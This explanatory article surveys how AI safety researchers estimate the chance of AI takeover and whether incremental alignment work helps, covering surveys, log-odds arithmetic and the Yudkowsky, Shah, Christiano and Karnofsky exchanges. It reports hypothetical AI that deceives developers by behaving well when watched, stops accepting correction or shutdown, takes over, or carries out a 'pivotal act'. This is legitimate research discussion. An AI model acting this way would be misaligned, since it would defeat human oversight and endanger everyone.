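# How AI safety researchers estimate the chance that modest, incremental alignment efforts will succeed

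## What is being estimated, and how far the estimates differ

Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, estimate the probability of the outcome they fear most, that AI systems end up in control of the world instead of humans. Their estimates run from under 1% to over 99% and reflect a practical disagreement. Some researchers think humanity has a fair chance even if AI companies only handle their present systems somewhat better than they do now, while others think this would hardly help and that a large change of course is needed. The argument stayed among specialists for years before reaching a wide public in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

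Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. That last condition accounts for most of the difficulty. Developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces outputs, people or other programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A system that scores well may have acquired the aim its developers had in mind, or some other aim that happened to earn the same scores. The difference might show only when conditions changed, for example when nobody was checking.

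In an AI takeover, AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, whether or not humans die. Researchers who worry about this mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the danger. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that an attempt with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read.

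The usual argument that a capable AI would seek control has two steps, which appear as numbered theses in an exchange that Econlib (2016) published. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a more capable system is not automatically a kinder one. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same means, such as more resources, better technology and influence over the people in charge. An AI built to make paperclips could have reason to harm humans without hating them, because they consist of atoms that could go into paperclips. The sceptic in the exchange agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the first thesis too full of jargon to judge. Even if both steps are correct, they show only what a system with far-reaching goals would have reason to do, not whether training produces such systems.

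The incremental approach is to improve how companies train, test and deploy current AI systems, without halting development or building a new theoretical foundation. A company might run more tests before release, including some in which the system has no sign that anyone is watching. It might pay for more accurate training feedback, so that answers that only look right no longer score highly. Or it might release a model to a small group some months before opening it to everyone. Proposals that are not incremental include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a treaty.

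"Low-dignity" is a harsher name for a world that makes only modest efforts at alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, introduced "dignity" in his post "Death with Dignity" as a measure of how much an action raises the log odds of human survival. Holden Karnofsky later described a "minimal-dignity future" in which the field working on AI takeover risk neither grows nor makes surprising discoveries.

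### Why two probabilities may not be comparable

People use "doom" for several outcomes, and one person's estimate can differ widely depending on which is meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists existential catastrophe, human extinction and permanent disempowerment among the meanings in use. In the comments under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a poll from February 2026, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction within the following 300 years. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of extinction of roughly 9%, so a newspaper could accurately report either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's estimate of the danger.

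Some estimates also leave out a whole route to the bad outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point with a small identity. Let *E* be a permanent existential outcome and *C* a specified civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The second term covers cases in which humans gradually and permanently lose control without the catastrophe happening. Anyone who gives an estimate of the first term alone as the total is assuming that the second is zero.

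The estimates also cover different periods. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Other estimates run to 2050 or 2100, and some have no end date. Extending the period cannot lower the risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers uses this to compare differently worded questions, since a 5% chance within a hundred years means at least a 5% chance over all time.

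The assumed level of effort is harder to see because most questions do not mention it, so respondents rely on their own forecasts of how hard companies and governments will try. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania suspected that some optimists give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their optimism is no argument against a ban. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose organisers took a question from a survey of AI researchers and made it touch on effort by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the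 added word.

### What researchers answer

The February 2026 poll asked people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers shared. The write-up does not give the number of people who received the questions, so the response rate is unknown. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question does not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

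The median also depends on who attended. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and guessed that those views make up about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers conceded that the group was selected. Selecting people who already work on existential risk presumably pushes the median up. If there were too few guests from MIRI's circle or the campaign for a pause, two of the camps another commenter wanted represented, that would push it down.

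The attendees were also divided over the incremental approach itself. According to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, some thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially mitigated the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought that current models are already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. When the organisers asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Because the question was about additional resources, respondents could leave out technical research and still think it indispensable.

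An older survey came closer to asking about effort. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. He reported the results in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of insufficient technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. For the first question, Bensinger told respondents to compare the real world with one that makes an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work for 200 subjective years before advanced AI arrives.

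Even with that instruction, respondents interpreted the question differently. One imagined alignment research going "much better" rather than an ideal effort. Another, who answered 15%, would have doubled that if the imagined researchers had been building the AI themselves rather than handing a blueprint to builders who might ignore it. The similarity between the 20% or 30% of 2021 and the 25% of 2026 doesn't show that opinion has held steady, because a future can fall far short of its potential without extinction or disempowerment.

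AI researchers in general give lower figures than safety researchers do. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and on one version of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Scher told TVW that the median was something like 10%. Both medians are consistent with the survey, because AI Impacts randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, and each version had a median of 5% or 10%. For a survey dated December 2024, Hanania reports a median of 10%, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%. Two polls in autumn 2026 were smaller. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction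 or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and others said that too little is known to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Karnofsky, 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei's figure is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, which need not involve a takeover.

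In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all such numbers, because nobody has derived them from a validated model or method and writing a guess as a percentage gives it no more authority. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. These are good reasons not to read "25%" like a weather forecast. They are weaker reasons against using the numbers to find out where two people disagree, provided that each can say what their number depends on.

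### The arithmetic of odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. If better testing and slower releases together doubled the odds, 1 to 1 would become 2 to 1, or about 67%, and 1 to 999 would become 2 to 999, or about 0.2%.

| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
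|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of survival. Each doubling of the odds always adds about 0.69 to *x*. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If effort adds to *x* at a steady rate, this is the logistic success curve, which gives the chance of success for each level of effort. Its slope with respect to *x* is *p*(1 − *p*), about 250 times greater at 50% than at 0.1%. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs to double the odds ten times to reach an even chance.

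Yampolskiy's 99.9% and Karnofsky's 50%, read as chances of failure, correspond to the first and fourth rows of the table. Two people with those estimates could agree that a reform doubles the odds of success, yet one would consider it negligible and the other excellent. Yudkowsky's "dignity" removes this difference by measuring progress in log odds, so a doubling counts the same whatever the starting odds. According to *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, the motive is that people who see no decent chance of survival tend to give up, and aiming for dignity lets them keep working without talking themselves into hope.

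Small gains can still be worthwhile near the bottom of the curve. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, an early thread on the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, pointed out that governments had spent over $100 million tracking asteroids, even though the yearly risk was about one in 100 million. But the low starting point makes incremental work look poor compared with anything that might multiply the odds a thousandfold.

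### Whether small steps add up

The steady rate is an assumption. If alignment requires a discovery that nobody has made, more testing might not change the log odds.

Wei Dai took a position of this kind in the same LessWrong thread in August 2013, citing his earlier post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. He was replying to Shulman, who had argued that AI only moderately smarter than humans could do much of the safety work while its designers tested copies of it, read its internal states and restricted what it did. Shulman reasoned that if 10 to 50 humans could solve the problem within 50 years, a few hundred such AIs running 1,200 times faster should need less than a month, and they could improve the controls on themselves as they went. Dai replied that making superintelligence safe amounts to solving deep problems in philosophy, and that "incremental improvements to the control mechanisms"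 cannot do that. He expected such AIs to be better at technical problems than at philosophical ones, and so to speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the work of making it safe. He added that humans would have almost no time to check fifty years of work done in a month.

In reply, Shulman proposed cutting the work into small pieces that people can verify, such as a machine-checkable proof of one lemma, and having the systems check one another. He agreed that competition was the biggest challenge for the plan, since it needs a period when rivals do not race ahead. His reply answers the worry about checking better than the one about philosophy, where it is often unclear what would count as a verified piece.

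In a later forum argument about Yudkowsky's pessimism, one participant said that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core thinks alignment is impossible with methods that build on current machine learning. Another thought that people disagreed more about how hard the problem is than about how powerful those methods are, and proposed testing this by asking each person how large the risk would be if nobody did any further research explicitly aimed at alignment.

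In an invented example, Anna answers that the chance of survival is 10% without further research and 70% with the research she expects. Ben answers 0.1% and 0.2%, and Carla answers 50% and 67%. Ben and Carla both think research roughly doubles the odds, so they disagree only about how hard the problem is to begin with. Anna starts lower than Carla but ends slightly higher because she thinks research multiplies the odds by 21. A survey that recorded only the final figures would group Anna with Carla, although they disagree sharply about what happens if the research stops.

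## Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's view is much like that of Ben, the hypothetical person who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% without further research and 0.2% with it. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong, writing that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was unattainable. He mostly wrote "0%" but did not commit to an exact figure. At one point he imagined companies trying a scheme whose chance looked "more like 0.1% than 0".

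The post describes how incremental work might turn out if it went fairly well. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, develops methods that let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, notice that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody can tell them, because detecting a possible plot doesn't show anyone how to build a safe system. They carry on, since the evidence is uncertain and rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world about a year later, because nobody would have a solution to use in the extra time.

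Yudkowsky measured effort in log odds partly to keep people working and partly because he expected to be wrong about something. If his mistake meant that alignment was easier than he thought, humanity could benefit only if it already had capable researchers and companies willing to listen. He warned against counting on such a mistake, because an engineer who is wrong about rocketry usually finds that the rocket explodes sooner than expected, and rarely that it needs half the fuel.

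The measure did not determine how hard Yudkowsky himself should work. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, where the logistic success curve is steep, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

### The jokes in the post and the warning about miracles

Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, readers were unsure how much of it to believe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, endorsed a clarification in which Rob Bensinger explained that only two parts were jokes: the title, which announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the final answer, which pretended that everything before it was an April Fool's joke. The pessimism was sincere, although "0%" was loose wording.

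Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team was this pessimistic. Five MIRI researchers had answered his 2021 survey, which asked for the chance that the future loses most of its value because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intend. They answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five gave at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome. Soares's own estimate had changed over time. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that he saw a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He later raised his estimate to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and he decided that some of the key people were less competent than he had thought. His opinion of the people involved seems to have affected his estimate at least as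 much as any technical result.

Much of the post warns against assuming that a clever scheme can work on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that companies will cooperate, that tools for reading AI systems will mature in time, and that AI progress will slow down. If each has a one-in-five chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8%. Otherwise the researcher's plan will be of little use, even if some other piece of luck turns up. Yudkowsky adds that desperate schemes are often harmful, partly because their inventors use the same reasoning to dismiss objections.

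He also discounted first impressions very heavily. He wrote that if a scheme in a complicated, untested field looks 40% likely to work, its real chance is 0%. Even one that seemed certain to him might have a 50% chance in practice. Plans do tend to go worse than expected, but he cited no record of past projects to support a discount this large. A near-zero estimate requires a discount of about this size.

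### One critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. He set what he considered a low bar, saying he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that practically all the difficulty lay in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that anyone who managed this could probably bring the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort.

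This fits badly with the idea that effort adds to the log odds of survival at a steady rate. Going from a 1% chance of survival to 95% means doubling the odds about eleven times, yet on this account it would take only a little extra work once someone had found the right approach.

Yudkowsky's argument that bears most on the incremental approach is about the first critical try, when someone first runs an AI that is able to take over. Engineers normally make something safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. They can do this with weak AI systems, because people survive the failures and can learn from them. Once a system can take over, a failure of alignment kills the people who would have fixed it. Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He wrote that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which bright ideas worked. He thought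 people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to be robust.

His example of such a method comes from machine learning. A neural network learns by passing an error signal backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of a curve called its activation function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Ten layers of sigmoids can therefore shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, before counting the effect of the connections between them. Researchers later adopted a simpler function, max(*x*, 0), whose slope is 1 wherever *x* is positive, so the signal gets through. This function is very easy to write down, but it took decades to discover, test and popularise.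 Yudkowsky expected developers to reach the first critical try while alignment researchers were still using their equivalent of sigmoids.

They would also be short of time. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A careful leader could not protect anyone by running only a weak, safe system, because a less careful rival would build a strong one. The leader would need what he called a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop every other project. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said he did not advocate it. He argued that any AI able to carry out such an act would be dangerous, so using only weak AI would not avoid the first critical try.

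Yudkowsky also thought that most people in AI safety chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise. He saw no plan that held up on first inspection. Someone could accept everything he says about AI and still reject this judgment of the field, since it is a claim about which research will matter, and he offered no test that others could apply without sharing his judgment.

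The argument about the critical try is very hard to dispute by itself, since people cannot, by definition, undo a permanent takeover. But a single try is not hopeless if the developer has already learned most of what it needs to know from earlier, harmless failures. Yudkowsky thought it would not have, because some problems, such as a system that behaves well in order to fool its developers, appear only when the system is clever enough. He reasoned that if this problem appears about midway through the list of problems, ordered by when they arise, then around half of them will first appear after it. He offered this as a guess, for want of better information.

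### Shah's case for surviving by luck

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, had argued with Yudkowsky over much of this in writing in November 2021, and Soares and others had joined in. Shah agreed that developers would eventually build systems capable of far-reaching plans, and that such systems would be very dangerous if they had bad goals. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky for three reasons. He thought some safety methods raise the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal, even though they do not solve alignment. He also thought training might give an AI a good enough goal without much effort. Finally, he expected people to coordinate to some extent and avoid the riskiest projects.

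To illustrate the first reason, he described an AI that writes plans and leaves humans to carry them out. A harmful plan would cause extinction only if it were too complicated for the people following it to notice where it led. A method like this is enough if AI can end the period of danger before it can deceive people that thoroughly. Yudkowsky thought the ability to deceive would come first. In his view, an AI whose alignment research is good enough to save the world is dangerous because the work requires so much ability, and asking for a safe version is like asking for "nonwet water".

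He pressed Shah for concrete examples of such help. Shah suggested an assistant that examines a neural network and gives its parts names that people can understand. Another assistant might rewrite the network as readable computer code. A third might search for inputs that make a system do something humans would rate as bad, so that developers could train on those cases or use them as tests. All three are incremental, and Shah thought they would reduce the risk significantly.

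Yudkowsky replied that people confuse three very different kinds of AI help with alignment. The first would come from an AI smart enough to write the textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough to kill everyone. The second is help with reviewing the literature, which is safe but too weak to matter. If literature reviews could save the world, he said, funders should already be spending at least $50 million on them. The third, which Shah had in mind, is finding clever ways to translate a network's internals into human language. Yudkowsky said that this had always been the plan and that he did not expect it to be enough.

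Yudkowsky had many ideas of his own for making networks easier to read, and at the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 of them might yield three that worked. He still expected the world to die, because a readable network would give people stronger evidence that the system was planning to kill them but no way to make it stop. Shah answered that searching for bad behaviour and then training against it is an attempt to change the system, so at least one of his proposals did more than give a warning. He predicted that Yudkowsky would call this playing tricks with the training process, and they did not settle whether such tricks could work.

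The disagreement became clearer when they discussed a simple training method. A company has an AI reply to messages on the internet, and people mark the replies as good or bad. At this stage the AI is too weak to manipulate them. Later the company uses a much more capable version for work that nobody could rate in advance. Shah saw no particular reason to think the good behaviour would carry over, and no strong reason to think it wouldn't. Yudkowsky expected the AI's skill at pursuing goals to carry over and its corrigibility to fail, meaning roughly that it would no longer let people correct it or shut it down if they had built it imperfectly.

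Soares argued that this difference was to be expected because every task in training rewards the habits of thought that make a system effective, while particular human values have no such general use. MIRI researchers had also tried for years to describe a capable agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. Soares said they had hoped to show that the conflict between capability and corrigibility was only superficial, but had failed. Shah pointed out that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that training on human ratings stays fairly close to those values.

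Neither of them gave a percentage for survival, but Shah explained why he could not accept Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate. At each step he could agree that a *guarantee* of safety would require a solution to the problem at hand, but not that humanity was almost certainly dead without one. He saw ways to survive that involved luck and did not reflect well on civilization, but they did "not seem as improbable as the word 'miracle' would imply".

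Yudkowsky compared the situation to building a rocket. A rocket explodes unless its designers have controlled every part of it, because the forces are so large compared with the strength of the materials, and the first four launches may fail even after careful work. People who picture their plan succeeding and then subtract a little for bad luck end up far too hopeful. This is a good reason to give a low estimate, but not one as low as 0.1%, because "rockets usually explode on their first flight" is compatible with a 10% or 20% chance of success. To go lower, Yudkowsky has to show that alignment leaves much less room for error than rocketry, and for that he relied on the technical arguments that Shah found inconclusive.

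Shah proposed a bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. But the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everybody, and Shah conceded that nobody could bet on that. Yudkowsky did not deny that researchers can learn from milder failures. For example, the researchers who hoped to make major advances in AI at a Dartmouth summer project in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, though not how to build AI.

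### What Christiano concedes

Paul Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" the month it was published, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He begins with nineteen points of agreement. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist. He also agrees that there may be no consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a serious risk every year, and that the world may change beyond recognition within years, possibly months, after AI starts to have a large effect on it.

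Christiano is hardly more optimistic than Yudkowsky about how people will respond. In 2019 he thought humanity had a 50–50 chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He thinks an agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and cheating was less tempting. Like Yudkowsky, he believes many alignment projects do not address the main difficulties. Companies will probably be able to sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

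Christiano also accepts the warning about miracles. He advises against assuming that alignment is easy in a particular way, because even if it is easy, the guess about how will probably be wrong. When things look hopeless, he recommends trying to raise the log odds of success, which is Yudkowsky's measure. His advice on how to work under bad odds is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, but he gives ordinary research a much better chance of raising the odds by a useful amount.

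### Why Christiano expects more from ordinary research

Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with a different claim, that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a network, and work on open theoretical questions. However, nothing forces companies to wait for the answers. On this view, having only one try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for science. Someone who believes this has good reason to work on testing requirements and slower releases, which Yudkowsky thinks would only delay catastrophe.

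The two also disagree about the order in which problems appear. Yudkowsky had argued that perhaps half the problems are hidden behind deception and would remain after researchers solved it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance by deliberately creating it in systems too weak to do harm. He argues that the later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, since everyone dies otherwise, and that solving it lets them go on to study the rest. This works as long as the later problems also appear in a form that people can survive, which Yudkowsky doubted.

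Much then depends on whether AI systems can do useful alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects them to help in small ways at first, by suggesting ideas, pointing out problems and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research as a whole, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He therefore sees no need for a single pivotal act. Aligned systems could lower the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and taking up resources and opportunities that an unaligned system could otherwise use to grow.

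Faster research improves the odds only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, or if companies give alignment a larger share of the work. If dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace, and AI then doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the ten years shrink to five and researchers get through the same amount of alignment work as before. Christiano concedes that AI help does not make the problem go away. He brings up AI's help with alignment only to rebut the idea that self-improving AI would quickly reach lethal levels of capability while alignment research stood still.

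People would also have to check what the AI systems produce. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can check a plan powerful enough to save the world, because the plan relies on things that the AI knows and its human overseers do not. Christiano answers that in nearly every field of research, verifying a solution is much easier than finding one. His examples of AI help, such as finding a fault in a proposal, fit this claim well. Wei Dai's 2013 objection about the philosophical parts of the problem still applies.

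Yudkowsky's pessimism about training drew on evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet they ended up using contraception. Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison because developers can choose what they train for. He thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, humans would quite likely have those traits up to the present limits of human ability. If the friendliest and cleverest people ran the breeding and kept monitoring the results, the traits might last far beyond those limits. He calls this conclusion tentative. It depends on whether developers can tell real friendliness from a good imitation, and Yudkowsky thinks they would lose that ability as the systems became more intelligent.

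Christiano's broadest complaint is that Yudkowsky is too confident about how hard alignment is. Society has spent very little effort on alignment, and he says that MIRI on its own could not have solved most of the problems that established scientific fields solve routinely. So MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence about whether one exists. Similarly, a flaw in one way of using a research tool does not show that the tool is useless, because later researchers may find a better way. He concludes that nobody really knows how hard alignment is, though he adds that it may be very hard and that people may fail even if it is easy.

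This kind of ignorance counts more against a near-zero estimate than against a middling one, since someone who estimates 0.1% claims to know that almost every route fails. Christiano thinks that success can come by several routes, and that a good deal of the total chance of survival comes from possible worlds where alignment is easier. He also says that it would be historically unusual for ordinary policy work to bring about strict controls on powerful computers, but that the probability of this still seems much higher than Yudkowsky's figure for survival as a whole. By his own description, however, he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. They show where Yudkowsky's case needs more support, but do not establish that the easier worlds are likely.

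### The correction on point 22

Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be deeply alien and to know many things about the world that humans do not. In the twenty-second disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replied that AI systems have such large advantages in speed and cost that they could transform the world well before they needed a superhuman understanding of it. He originally added that they would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then. After a commenter objected, Christiano agreed in the comments that this claim was incorrect, and the post now marks the phrase as retracted.

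AI systems that are still worse than people at many things may speed up alignment research, but people will have to keep contributing. That makes careful incremental work in the meantime more important, because developers cannot count on early AI systems to do all of the research.

### What Christiano's percentages cover

The 2022 reply gives no overall probability, but Christiano published several in 2023 for different outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This includes deaths from wars or terrorism unrelated to a takeover. His estimate that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years was 46%, made up of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia.

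*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 46% as Christiano's estimate, although less than half of it concerns takeover. His figures imply a 78% chance of avoiding takeover. He was forecasting what will happen and did not tie the figures to a stated level of effort, so readers cannot tell from them how much worse he thinks things would go if companies and researchers did less.

Christiano came closer to answering that in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he estimated that the risk from AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He thought that having many well-informed people, a good theoretical picture and better evidence about whether the problem was real might cut this to 5%. One additional person could perhaps achieve a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile. He acknowledged that many others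 who care about AI risk gave figures higher than his 10%.

If one treats the 10% as a chance of failure, cutting it to 5% slightly more than doubles the odds of success. If the chance of success started at 0.1%, one person's work that doubled the odds would add about one-fiftieth as much to that chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky would not agree that the work doubles the odds.

### Two camps

A reviewer of the exchange, writing on LessWrong in December 2023, divided much of the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". "Prosers" comes from *prosaic alignment*, the attempt to align AI with methods close to those developers already use. The reviewer counted Christiano and most safety researchers at AI companies as Prosers, and put MIRI and people working on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents mostly among the Poets, with some reservations about Yudkowsky. The reviewer traced Christiano's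 disagreements to three sources: how fast AI will improve once it approaches human ability, whether prosaic methods can work, and what kinds of argument people should accept in the debate.

A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* wrote that most people working on alignment have held views closer to Christiano's on the points where he and Yudkowsky disagree. This is one person's impression, and even if accurate, it is weak evidence that alignment is feasible, because people who think the problem is hopeless have less reason to work on it.

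The third source of disagreement makes the other two hard to settle. Christiano writes that if twenty years of experience really support Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help him predict events better than people who lack them. He offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky thought suitable. Like Shah's bet, the offer works only if the two views imply different things about the years before the first critical try. Christiano thinks they do, and that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous decade, he would have lost on many of them.

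### Playing to one's outs

Other replies to "Death with Dignity" objected to its mood rather than its estimate of the odds. One widely praised comment said that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally equivalent to giving up, whatever the chance of success. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on risks from AI, proposed "play to your outs" as an alternative. In card games, an out is a card still in the deck that would turn a losing position into a winning one. A player who is far behind identifies their outs and plays so as to be ready if one comes.

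In reply, Ladish disputes Yudkowsky's attitude but not his estimate. Ladish's advice suits someone who puts survival at 0.1% as well as someone who puts it at 50%. It recommends much the same behaviour as maximising log odds, but changes what people tell themselves they are doing. Bensinger defended Yudkowsky's framing as useful for some people, and thought that minds differ too much for one attitude to suit everyone.

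The comparison with cards is imperfect because a card player knows what is in the deck and can count the cards that would help, while an alignment researcher does not know which lucky developments are possible. A researcher who relies entirely on one such development is making the mistake Yudkowsky warned against. It is safer to do work that would be useful under many kinds of luck, such as training people to run large experiments or finding out what current systems are doing internally.

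## Karnofsky's argument that luck and modest effort could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, tried to picture a few outs, or ways humanity could still avoid AI takeover, in a March 2023 LessWrong post. Its title, "Success without dignity", was a play on Yudkowsky's. He claimed that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even in a minimal-dignity future, by which he meant something like more than 10%.

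In such a future, the field working on takeover risk stays about as it was in March 2023, but AI companies could still do a lot of safety work for their own reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what happens if nobody tries. It also covers only AI takeover, so a future in which a human dictator used obedient AI to rule the world would count as a success.

Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum chance of success but did not say how much higher he thought the true figure was. On a logistic success curve, a small improvement raises the chance of success about ninety times as much at 10% as at 0.1%. He concluded that people are not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that every improvement helps. He did not mean this as reassurance, and he warned that readers would easily find ways for his story to fail.

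### Getting the first safe systems

Karnofsky's story has two stages. In the first, a developer builds AI that is both safe and "human-level-ish", his term for roughly as capable as skilled humans, though better at some things and worse at others. He assumes the developer would train it much as models were trained in 2023. The developer would first pretrain it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever behaviour earns high scores. Karnofsky thinks this process is likely, but not certain, to produce something dangerous by default.

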